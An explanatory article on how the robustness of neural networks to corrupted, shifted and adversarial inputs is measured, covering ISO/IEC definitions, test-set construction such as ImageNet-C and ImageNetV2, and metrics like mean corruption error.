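# Measuring how well neural networks hold up when their inputs change: metrics, regression analyses, sample size and reporting

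## What is compared when robustness is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Some networks classify inputs, such as photographs by the kind of object they show, while others predict quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. Developers usually judge a network by its score on test data that were not used in training but resemble the inputs they expect. In use, the inputs often differ from these because a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys another scanner, or somebody alters a file to fool the system. Robustness is a network's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs change in such ways, and measuring it means quantifying how much performance is lost.

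Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, ran 1,174 ready-trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then added Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to the images and scored the models again. Two of the models were almost level on the clean images, with 78.84 and 78.42 per cent correct. On the noisy images they scored 59.22 and 30.50 per cent. A gap of 0.42 points had become a gap of 28.72, and nothing in the clean scores gave warning of it. (The two models differ in size, input resolution and training data, so this pair alone does not explain the gap.)

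Measuring robustness requires comparing a model's scores on a clean test set and a changed one. The clean set contains data like those the model was built for, while the changed set contains inputs that somebody altered or collected under other conditions. The figure of 59.22 per cent alone does not measure robustness, because a network could score 59 per cent on both clean and noisy images, which would make it mediocre even though noise did not lower its accuracy. The clean score minus the changed score is the drop. Here the drops are 19.62 and 47.92 percentage points.

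### The definition, and what it leaves open

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls an AI system robust if it can keep its level of performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish that if "any" is meant literally. Another ISO/IEC document, which *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) quotes, uses the weaker phrase "under a variety of circumstances".

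Research definitions are closer to something one can compute. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) treats robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance, which is again the drop in correctness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) adds that someone has to specify the changes and that performance has to stay within an acceptable tolerance.

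*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim about it must specify both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Which quantity should hold steady depends on which errors do the most harm. In a video filter for children, letting a harmful clip through is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the important measure is precision, the share of admitted clips that really are harmless. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms and would track recall, the share of thieves detected. Poor lighting could lower a network's recall while leaving its precision steady.

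The kind of input a network should be robust to matters just as much. The ISO/IEC report rejects "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as a goal, because a network might meet it fully on unusual inputs from its own field and fail it completely on inputs from another.

### Four kinds of change

A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or a typing error, that a program makes to an input and that isn't meant to deceive the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known set of corrupted inputs, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. They propose measuring how often the network is still right when its inputs degrade in ways that someone could list beforehand. If f(x) is the network's answer to input x, y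 the true label and c a corruption, this is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions in proportion to how often they occur.

In a natural shift, the data come from a different source without anyone altering them, and the evaluation tests whether performance carries over. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the same series, gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany that receives Austrian German. The draft counts this as a condition outside the intended domain of use, whereas background chatter or a cheap microphone lies inside it. A drop in performance on Austrian German is therefore not necessarily a defect, but users will want to know about it.

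An adversarial input is one that a search has altered, within a set limit, to make the model being tested fail. A score on such inputs measures the worst case, meaning how much damage a deliberate attacker could do within that limit. Hendrycks and Dietterich stress the contrast with corruption such as random noise, which does not depend on the classifier. A network can handle random noise well and still fail on a searched alteration of the same size, so neither score can replace the other.

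The last kind of change, a different mix of cases, is the easiest to overlook because each input may look ordinary. The ISO/IEC draft describes a speech system intended for equal numbers of men and women but used by a population that is 80 per cent male. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system gets 94 per cent of men's utterances right and 86 per cent of women's. With equal numbers it scores 90 per cent. With 80 per cent men it scores 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 86 = 92.4 per cent, and with 20 per cent men it scores 87.6 per cent. The network processes each speaker's utterances as before, and only the weights in the average change. Robustness to this kind of change is measured by how the overall score changes when common cases become rare and rare ones common, and the score can rise.

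Tamponi and colleagues report that researchers usually divide robustness into only two categories, adversarial and natural, and count both environmental noise and data from a new source as natural. It helps to separate noise from new-source data when measuring robustness. A program can corrupt the same photograph that the network has just classified, so each clean input can be compared with its altered version. Austrian recordings have no matching originals, so a lower score on them may partly reflect harder sentences.

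### Keeping the score and keeping the output

So far "performance" has meant correctness, which one checks against labels, the known right answers. The word is also often used for what the standards call stability, which is whether the network gives the *same* answer after the change, right or wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich write stability as the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), where ε is a small disturbance. Measuring it doesn't require the true label y. For example, one can swap neighbouring letters in a million unlabelled sentences, or add a random web address to the end of each, and count how often the output changes. The ISO/IEC draft lists both tests.

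Either a network's accuracy or its outputs can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right and 800 of their 1,000 noisy versions right. Its accuracy has not dropped, but the noise may have made 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, in which case at least 200 outputs changed.

The opposite case, a prediction that is stable but wrong, is more dangerous in practice because it looks reliable. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild alterations (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) to test images. They scored each image's consistency by how often the predicted label stayed the same and how far the network's confidence moved. On a benchmark of retinal scans, the models' average consistency was far above their accuracy,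 and many of the wrong predictions were stable. The pattern persisted when they trained a model from scratch on retinal images. Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy arose because the official training and test sets hold the classes in different proportions. Correcting for that removed about 40 per cent of the gap.

An inequality in the same paper helps explain how this can happen. A classifier produces a raw score for every class and picks the highest. The margin is the highest score's lead over the second highest, and d is the length of the vector of changes that an alteration makes to the raw scores. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 × d. If the margin is 6 and d is 3, then √2 × d is about 4.24, so the label cannot flip. The inequality does not involve the true label, so a wide margin protects a wrong prediction from small disturbances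 just as well as a correct one.

Language models show the same pattern. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which models stayed consistently wrong when the wording changed but the meaning did not. When only the order of the answer options changed, the model gave the same wrong answer each time in all of these cases. Under paraphrase, it did so in 68.5 per cent of them.

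Stability is still worth measuring because it limits how much accuracy can change. If each clean input is paired with an altered version that has the same true label, accuracy can differ between the two sets only through inputs whose output changed. The drop in accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of outputs that changed. If a team finds that 3 per cent of outputs changed, it knows without labels that accuracy moved by at most 3 percentage points, but it needs labels to find out whether the network was accurate on the clean inputs.

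Sometimes a network's output should change when its input does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of Part 2, pairs stability with sensitivity, meaning that a network should ignore noise but respond to changes that carry information. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of a film review should change its rating if someone adds a glowing sentence.

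### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

TR 24029-1 sorts methods of assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods compute a metric on a data set, which an evaluator can use to find how many units in a batch are defective and how that number changes with conditions. Formal methods use mathematical proof to determine whether a system *always* stays within some bound over a stated range of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement to decide whether behaviour in a given scenario is satisfactory. Because they include subjective assessment, another team may not be able to reproduce the outcome.

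Proofs of robustness are limited in scope. A typical property in the Part 2 draft starts from one photograph that the network correctly labels "car" and asks whether every rotation of it within 5 degrees also gets that label. The method returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and a proof covers only that photograph. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. In their annual contest, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers, so results can differ for cases very close to the boundary.

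Statistical testing, by contrast, works on networks of any size and on changes that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a new hospital, but the ISO/IEC report warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything. It therefore recommends combining methods and treating each as a partial indicator. The report's basic statistical procedure, which Kim and colleagues used, is to score the system on a reference set, score it again on sets that represent the new circumstances, and check whether the drop is small enough.

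Around that comparison the report puts a workflow of six steps:

1. State the robustness goals, and choose the metrics that will show whether the system meets them.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol covering data, design and analysis.
3. Run the tests according to the protocol.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the system meets the goals; if not, return to whichever step was deficient.

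Choosing the metric before seeing the results matters because someone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that makes the system look good. The draft of Part 3 therefore also calls for fixing the pass threshold in advance.

### Scores as estimates

A developer wants to know a network's accuracy over all the inputs of a certain kind that it might meet, and a test score estimates this from a sample of them. Another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this sampling variation. For an accuracy p on n independently drawn examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

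A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For a score that is not too close to 0 or 100 per cent, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 88.1 to 91.9 per cent. If many teams drew fresh test sets and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Any quantity computed from a sample can have a confidence interval, including a difference between two scores. Kalita and Singh compared how well their consistency score and the network's own confidence spotted errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one family of networks, consistency did worse by 0.057, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The whole interval lies above zero, so chance in the sampling is a poor explanation for the difference. Such intervals cover only sampling error. If all the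 test photographs were taken on sunny days, the interval does not show how accurate the network is in other weather.

Linear regression describes how one number changes with another across many models or conditions. It fits a straight line, changed score = a + b × clean score, by choosing the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With a = −25 and b = 1.1 (made-up values), the predicted accuracy on the changed set is 63 per cent for a model with 80 per cent clean accuracy. If the model gets 66 per cent, its residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, is +3 points. In this field, "regression" can also describe a network that predicts quantities instead of classes.

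Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. It is easy to read too much into a high correlation. If every model in a collection lost exactly 30 points to noise, the correlation between clean and noisy scores would still be +1.

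## Building the clean and changed test sets

Badly built test sets can make a network appear to lose accuracy. Researchers can attribute a drop to the network only if they know what else differs between the clean and changed sets. Building the sets starts before data collection, with a description of the inputs the network is meant to handle and the changes it is likely to encounter.

### From the domain of use to the data

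The domain of use is the range of inputs that a network should handle. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 (2025) suggests describing it as a set of attributes with limits. For a network that detects pedestrians, these could be daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h and the roads of one country. Writing the limits down early prevents arguments after the results are in. For example, the domain of a German speech recogniser includes English technical terms that Germans use every day, even though they are rare, so failing on them counts as a failure inside the domain.

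Engineers can list the expected changes by working down from the domain or up from field data. In the first approach, they split driving conditions into weather, lighting and road surface, and keep splitting until they reach changes they can produce or photograph. They can do this before the system exists, but they will miss any change nobody thought of. In the second approach, they collect real failures and group them by cause. This can reveal unsuspected changes, but it requires a system that is already in use. Under the draft, engineers should record the type, variability and intensity of each change, with a justification. The draft also requires them to test meaningful combinations as well as single changes where possible, because fog at night, for example, may reduce performance more than the separate results for fog and for night suggest.

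The draft lists four ways to obtain the data: select existing examples, create new ones, search a collection for matching pairs, or transform existing examples. The choice largely determines which of three types of dataset the evaluator gets.

A *common dataset* is an ordinary sample of the domain, without changed versions of its inputs. The evaluator's program makes the changes during the test, for instance by adding typing errors to each sentence. A test of stability doesn't require labels for the sample.

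*Instance-level contrastive data* consist of pairs, each with a normal and an abnormal version of the same thing, such as one street corner photographed in clear weather and in fog. The two versions should differ only in the change under study. A difficult subject is then difficult in both versions, and the evaluator can identify the pairs where the network is right on the normal version and wrong on the abnormal one.

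*Set-level contrastive data* are two separate collections, which may differ in size and source. They allow a comparison of overall scores but not of individual inputs. They are often the only data available, because a patient scanned at one hospital has no matching scan from the other. The draft requires that the main difference between the collections be the one under study. This is hard to guarantee, since two hospitals usually differ in their patients as well as their scanners.

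### ImageNet-C: altering the same photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using programs to corrupt ImageNet's validation images, the photographs on which developers usually report accuracy. The programs produce three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four "digital" effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each of these 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 changed versions.

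The object, its pose, the background and the label stay the same across all versions of an image, and the mix of classes stays the same too, so a drop in performance cannot come from harder subjects. The list of corruptions is also fixed, which makes it difficult for researchers to report only the ones their model handles well.

The programs add randomness within a severity level where they can, so that each image gets its own fog cloud. Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions, because fog at level 3 may hide far more than a brightness change at level 3. The mean corruption error, which the next section explains, adjusts for this. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. Anyone building a similar set can account for the compression by saving the clean images in the same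 way and using the score on those as the baseline.

### ImageNetV2: collecting the test set again

Nobody altered the photographs in ImageNetV2. Classifiers had competed on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether they would do as well on new ones. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could:

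1. They gathered candidates from the photo site Flickr, with searches like the original ones and only from a similar upload period.
2. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, grids of 48 images and asked them to pick those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who picked it is the image's selection frequency.
3. They mixed original validation images into the grids, which gave them the selection frequencies of the originals in each class. They then drew ten new images per class with a similar spread of frequencies.
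4. They reviewed the result by hand and removed wrong labels, which left a set of 10,000 images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point at most in either direction. Years of tuning on the old test images probably don't explain it either, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have caused a similar drop in every model. But they considered the images themselves the most likely cause, so they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates with different selection rules.

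| Rule for choosing the ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the measured change in accuracy ranges from a loss of almost 12 points to a gain. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched images looked marginally easier for people, but the models' accuracy on them was still 11.8 points lower.

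Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would pick an image. The Flickr pool contains many poor images, whereas the originals had already passed a filter. If a Flickr image and an original both get a reading of 0.75, the Flickr image is therefore more likely to be a worse one whose reading was too high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads, based on ten flips of each. About one in 1,024 fair coins will land heads all ten times and so be matched, but about half of those will land tails on the next flip.

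In the paper's simplified model, the problem shrinks slowly as more workers rate each image. If n workers rate each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the chosen images has the intended quality and the rest resemble the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe how quality varies in that pool. With α = β = 2, about 29 per cent (4/14) of the new set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers per image, and about 9 per cent (4/44) with 40.

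To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2 per cent and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7 per cent, reversing the earlier order. The workers were screened more strictly than those in Recht and colleagues' study, so the levels are not comparable between the two studies, but they could not tell which set an image came from. The original ratings are also consistent with this result. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

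They then reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and recalculated the gap. Before reweighting, the gap averaged 11.7 ± 1.0 points across all models. Using the new ratings uncorrected reduced it to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise gave 4.6, and a fitted model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5. The 3.6 figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but even the uncorrected ratings halve the gap. A better model of the workers might reduce it further, because some workers accept almost anything. The original images have also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new images have passed only one.

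The networks still have a weakness, because images that fewer workers pick are harder for them but not for people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people classify the two sets about equally well. But most of the 11.7 points now has a known cause, and "new photographs from the same source" is a misleading description of it. A team that copies a test set can catch the bias with little extra work by matching on some of the ratings and checking the match on the others. Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original ratings and found that those used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

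### Design faults and how they show

Some changes to an input make its recorded label wrong. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, and enlarging a scan by 10 per cent makes a tumour look 10 per cent wider, so a network that predicts size would be scored against the wrong diameter. If a tenth of the changed inputs have wrong labels, even an ideal network's accuracy will drop by about ten percentage points. People can detect this problem by labelling a sample of both sets without seeing the recorded labels. Their answers will match the recorded labels on the clean inputs but not on the changed ones. For this reason, Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets that people had reviewed. One of them was ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Another researcher had questioned some of its labels, but he still found a substantial drop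 in accuracy after allowing for the doubtful ones.

If the clean and changed test sets cover different classes, the clean score is a distorted baseline. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. A shorter list is often easier, especially if it leaves out very similar classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, as ImageNet-A's does. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets about 76 per cent on all 1,000 classes, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90 per cent or more on clean images from the 200. Subtracting an ImageNet-A score from the 1,000-class accuracy would therefore understate the drop by about 14 points. Taori and colleagues avoided this by restricting the clean set to the classes in each changed set. A clean score that changes under this restriction is a sign of the problem.

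A different mix of classes has a similar effect even when the lists agree, as with the speech system whose score rose because more of its users were men. Comparing class counts reveals the difference. Calculating accuracy separately for each class on the changed set, then averaging the results using the clean set's proportions, corrects for it. When men and women count equally, the speech system's apparent gain disappears. For a network that predicts quantities, the range of the targets should be compared instead. If a forecast of electricity demand is always off by 5 per cent, the error is 2 gigawatts on autumn days with a demand of 40 gigawatts and 3 gigawatts on winter days with a demand of 60, an increase of half even though the relative error is the same.

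Overlap with the training data makes a network look too robust. The ISO/IEC draft advises keeping test content independent of training content in meaning, as far as is practical, so removing exact copies is not enough. Ten frames of one video are ten different files of the same scene. The corruptions themselves can overlap as well. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and want researchers to state it if they do, though they allow other distortions and ordinary cropping and mirroring. Earlier experiments that they review suggest why, since networks trained on one type of blur did not cope well with other types. A small drop on one blur next to a large drop on its relatives is therefore suspicious. They supply one additional corruption for each of the four categories, which makes such a comparison easy. (Tuning a model on the changed set is a milder form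 of the same fault, and a later section deals with it.)

The last fault is choosing the changed inputs by one model's errors. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, deliberately built ImageNet-A this way, partly to remove images that a network can classify using a shortcut such as the pasture behind a cow. They downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the set. The graduate students who built ImageNet-A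 estimated that they could classify about 90 per cent of its 7,500 images.

The ImageNet-A images are also hard for networks other than ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the filtering, scored around 2 per cent. But Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend when they plotted models' ImageNet-A accuracy against their clean accuracy. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 stayed close to the chance level of 0.5 per cent. Above ResNet-50, each additional point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such filtering, the initial drops in accuracy were smaller, and later models reduced them slowly. Much of a model's ImageNet-A score therefore depends on how its clean accuracy compares with that of ResNet-50, the network used for filtering.

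Swag, a language test, was filtered against existing models. When it came out, the best model scored 59 per cent and a human expert 85. Two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86. A filtered set is useful for finding failures, but the size of the drop on it does not measure how often such inputs occur. A bend in the accuracy trend at one model's accuracy is a sign of this kind of filtering, and the model used for filtering should be left out of the ranking.

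### Do synthetic changes predict natural ones?

Corrupting existing images takes much less work than collecting and labelling new ones. Taori and colleagues used 204 ImageNet models to test whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness on newly collected images. Because more accurate models tend to do better on both clean and changed inputs, they compared effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on changed inputs minus the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy by a trend fitted to ordinary models. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

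Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural shifts better than the average did, but none did so consistently. Training on those two did not produce much effective robustness on newly collected test sets. Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames. On one such test, the adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the trend on average. However, the ResNet-50 models among them scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network without adversarial training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

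A corruption score has little variation to explain on ImageNetV2, because clean accuracy predicts ordinary models' scores almost perfectly and even the best of the highly accurate models beat the trend by only about 2 points. By design, ImageNetV2's images also contain no extra fog or noise, so a weak correlation between corruption scores and accuracy on it doesn't show whether performance on artificial snow predicts performance in real snow.

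Later studies are more favourable to synthetic tests, though they measure something different. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and colour distortions, according to whether training on one helped with another. Across 21 models, the performance drops from two corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, against 0.10 for different categories, so a benchmark with five blurs and one colour change mostly measures robustness to blur.

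Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of random benchmarks and compared the drops on them with those on natural test sets. For ImageNetV2, more varied benchmarks had modestly higher correlations. The average was 0.691 with six corruptions from two categories, 0.751 with six corruptions from all six categories, and 0.785 with 18 corruptions, three from each category. The generally high correlations are less convincing, because they used the plain drop, and better models often have smaller drops on every test. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable clean accuracies, but the collection runs from the small ResNet-18 to very large networks with extra training data.

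Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared like with like more directly. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same collection of city photographs, and scored them on corrupted versions of such photographs and on real pictures taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The average score under corruption had a correlation of 0.759 with the score in real conditions. For individual conditions the results were uneven:

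| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions, but their own figures show that this goes too far for fog and night. Their main analysis also uses raw scores, so a generally better network will rank high on both corrupted images and real conditions, which may explain part of the 0.759. The result supports using corruptions to choose between candidate networks before an expensive field test. It does not contradict Taori and colleagues, because they removed the influence of clean accuracy and asked whether the extra robustness carries over.

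How realistic a corruption looks to people is not a reliable guide to whether it can be trusted. The artificial snow looks unlike real snow but still predicted performance in real snow well, while frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A team that wants to make a claim about fog should test on photographs of real fog.

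## Measuring the loss in classification

Testing a model on both test sets gives two accuracies, and the evaluator has to express the loss as a number. Common ways of doing this can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Drop, relative drop, error ratio and log-odds

Let a be the accuracy on the clean set and b the accuracy on the changed set, both as fractions. The drop is a − b. The relative drop, (a − b)/a, is the share of its clean accuracy that the model loses. The error ratio, (1 − b)/(1 − a), is the factor by which the error rate grows. The log-odds of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate, so the fall in log-odds is ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)).

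Suppose model A goes from 95 to 90 per cent and model B from 60 to 54.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 5 points | 6 points | A |
| Relative drop | 5.3% | 10% | A |
| Error ratio | 2.00 | 1.15 | B |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.25 | B |

The drop in accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants to know how many more mistakes to expect. If each model handles 1,000 inputs a day, the change causes 50 extra errors a day with A and 60 with B.

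The relative drop suits someone who benefits from each correct answer and wants to know what share of that benefit is lost. It misleads when guessing alone gets many answers right. If the task has two equally common classes, B's lead over guessing shrinks from 10 points to 4, a loss of 60 per cent, although the relative drop is only 10 per cent. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, addresses a similar problem. These models can answer some questions from the text alone, so one of its measures compares the loss with how much the image had contributed.

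The error ratio matters to people who have to deal with the errors. A clerk who corrects A's mistakes has twice as much work after the change, while a clerk who corrects B's has 15 per cent more. But the ratio becomes unstable when the clean error is very small. If a model's error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, the ratio is 4, though only three more inputs in 1,000 fail.

The fall in log-odds equals ln(a/b) plus the logarithm of the error ratio. For A these parts are 0.05 and 0.69, so among accurate models the fall depends mostly on the error ratio. Its size is the same whether one counts right or wrong answers, and it has no floor or ceiling, so it is useful for comparing models across a wide range of accuracies. However, it is hard to explain to a customer and is undefined at a score of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

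None of these measures removes the influence of clean accuracy. Effective robustness, covered in a later section, does so by comparing each model with a fitted trend.

### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C produces 75 changed scores per model, one for each corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduce them to one number by comparing each model with a fixed reference, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s,c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

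CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Researchers often multiply it by 100, so that AlexNet scores 100.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet's average error was 56.5 per cent for brightness and 88.6 per cent for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's corruption errors for the two were 57 and 80, which correspond to average error rates of about 32 and 71 per cent. Because errors are summed over the five severities, a separate analysis is needed to show how quickly a model gets worse as the corruption grows stronger.

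Comparing a model's error with a fixed reference can reveal a decline that comparing the model only with itself would miss. Suppose an update doubles a model's clean error from 5 to 10 per cent and its error under noise from 10 to 20 per cent. The ratio of noisy to clean error stays at 2, but the corruption error, which is measured against the reference, doubles. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) makes this argument for scores that use a reference. It treats these scores as a way to compare models and reports the worst scenario separately.

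The choice of reference can change how models rank by mCE. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which trains networks to predict the mCE of other networks, notes that a shared reference only rescales each corruption by a constant, so it doesn't change the order of the models on any single corruption. It can still change the order of their averages. For example, suppose model P has errors of 20 per cent on one corruption and 60 on another, and model Q has 30 and 48. With a reference whose errors are 40 and 80 per cent, P has an mCE of 62.5 and Q has 67.5. With a reference whose error is 60 per cent on both, P has 66.7 and Q has 65. The first reference has a lower error on the first corruption than on the second, which gives the first corruption more weight and favours P.

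### Relative mCE and its missing brackets

The formula for mCE doesn't include clean error, so a model can improve its mCE by becoming more accurate on everything, without losing any less to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which compares the model's loss with AlexNet's. They print it as

Relative CE(c) = [Σ E(s,c) − E(clean)] / [Σ E(s,c) − E(clean), both for AlexNet],

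where Σ adds up the five severities. Without further brackets, a reader cannot tell whether to subtract the clean error once, after adding, or at every severity.

The results can differ greatly. For example, a model might have errors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent and a clean error of 25 per cent, while the reference has errors of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent and a clean error of 45 per cent. Excluding the clean errors, the sums are 250 for the model and 350 for the reference.

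- Subtracting once gives (250 − 25)/(350 − 45) = 225/305 = 0.74.
- Subtracting at each severity gives (250 − 125)/(350 − 225) = 125/125 = 1.00.

Both models lose 25 points on average, so a measure of relative loss should give 1.00. Subtracting the clean error only once leaves most of the total error, so the result is close to the ordinary corruption error of 250/350 = 0.71.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's published numbers show that they subtracted the clean error at each severity, not just once. On JPEG compression, AlexNet's average error was 60.7 per cent and its clean error 43.5. ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 77 (on the scale where AlexNet is 100), so its average error was about 46.7 per cent, and its clean error was 23.9. Subtracting at each severity gives 22.8/17.2, or about 1.33, while subtracting once gives 0.81. Their table has 132 on the same scale, which matches 1.33 within rounding.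 Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, print the formula with the brackets in place. Running the example above through old code will show which version it calculates.

A weakness of the measure is that a corruption can dominate the average if it barely affects the reference. In the same JPEG figures, AlexNet lost only 17.2 points to compression, so every point that another model loses adds almost 6 to its score. SqueezeNet, a small network, lost about 39 points and scored 229.

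A model can also score well on mean corruption error (mCE) and poorly on relative corruption error. *From Code to Field* (2025) tested networks that diagnose diseases from photographs of mango leaves. Xception had a lower mCE than the ResNets, but its relative corruption error was above 130 for several types of noise, with ResNet-101 as the reference at 100.

### Scores from 2019 and since

Hendrycks and Dietterich published these results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs:

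| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

They concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed", and that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. In their figures, error averaged over all corruptions was 78.9 per cent for AlexNet and about 61 per cent for ResNet-50. Corruption therefore lowered accuracy by 35 and 37 points respectively, and the log-odds by 1.58 and 1.60, which supports the conclusion. But AlexNet lost 63 per cent of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 only 49 per cent, so the relative drop alone would suggest clear progress. The error ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.6, which on its own would suggest a decline.

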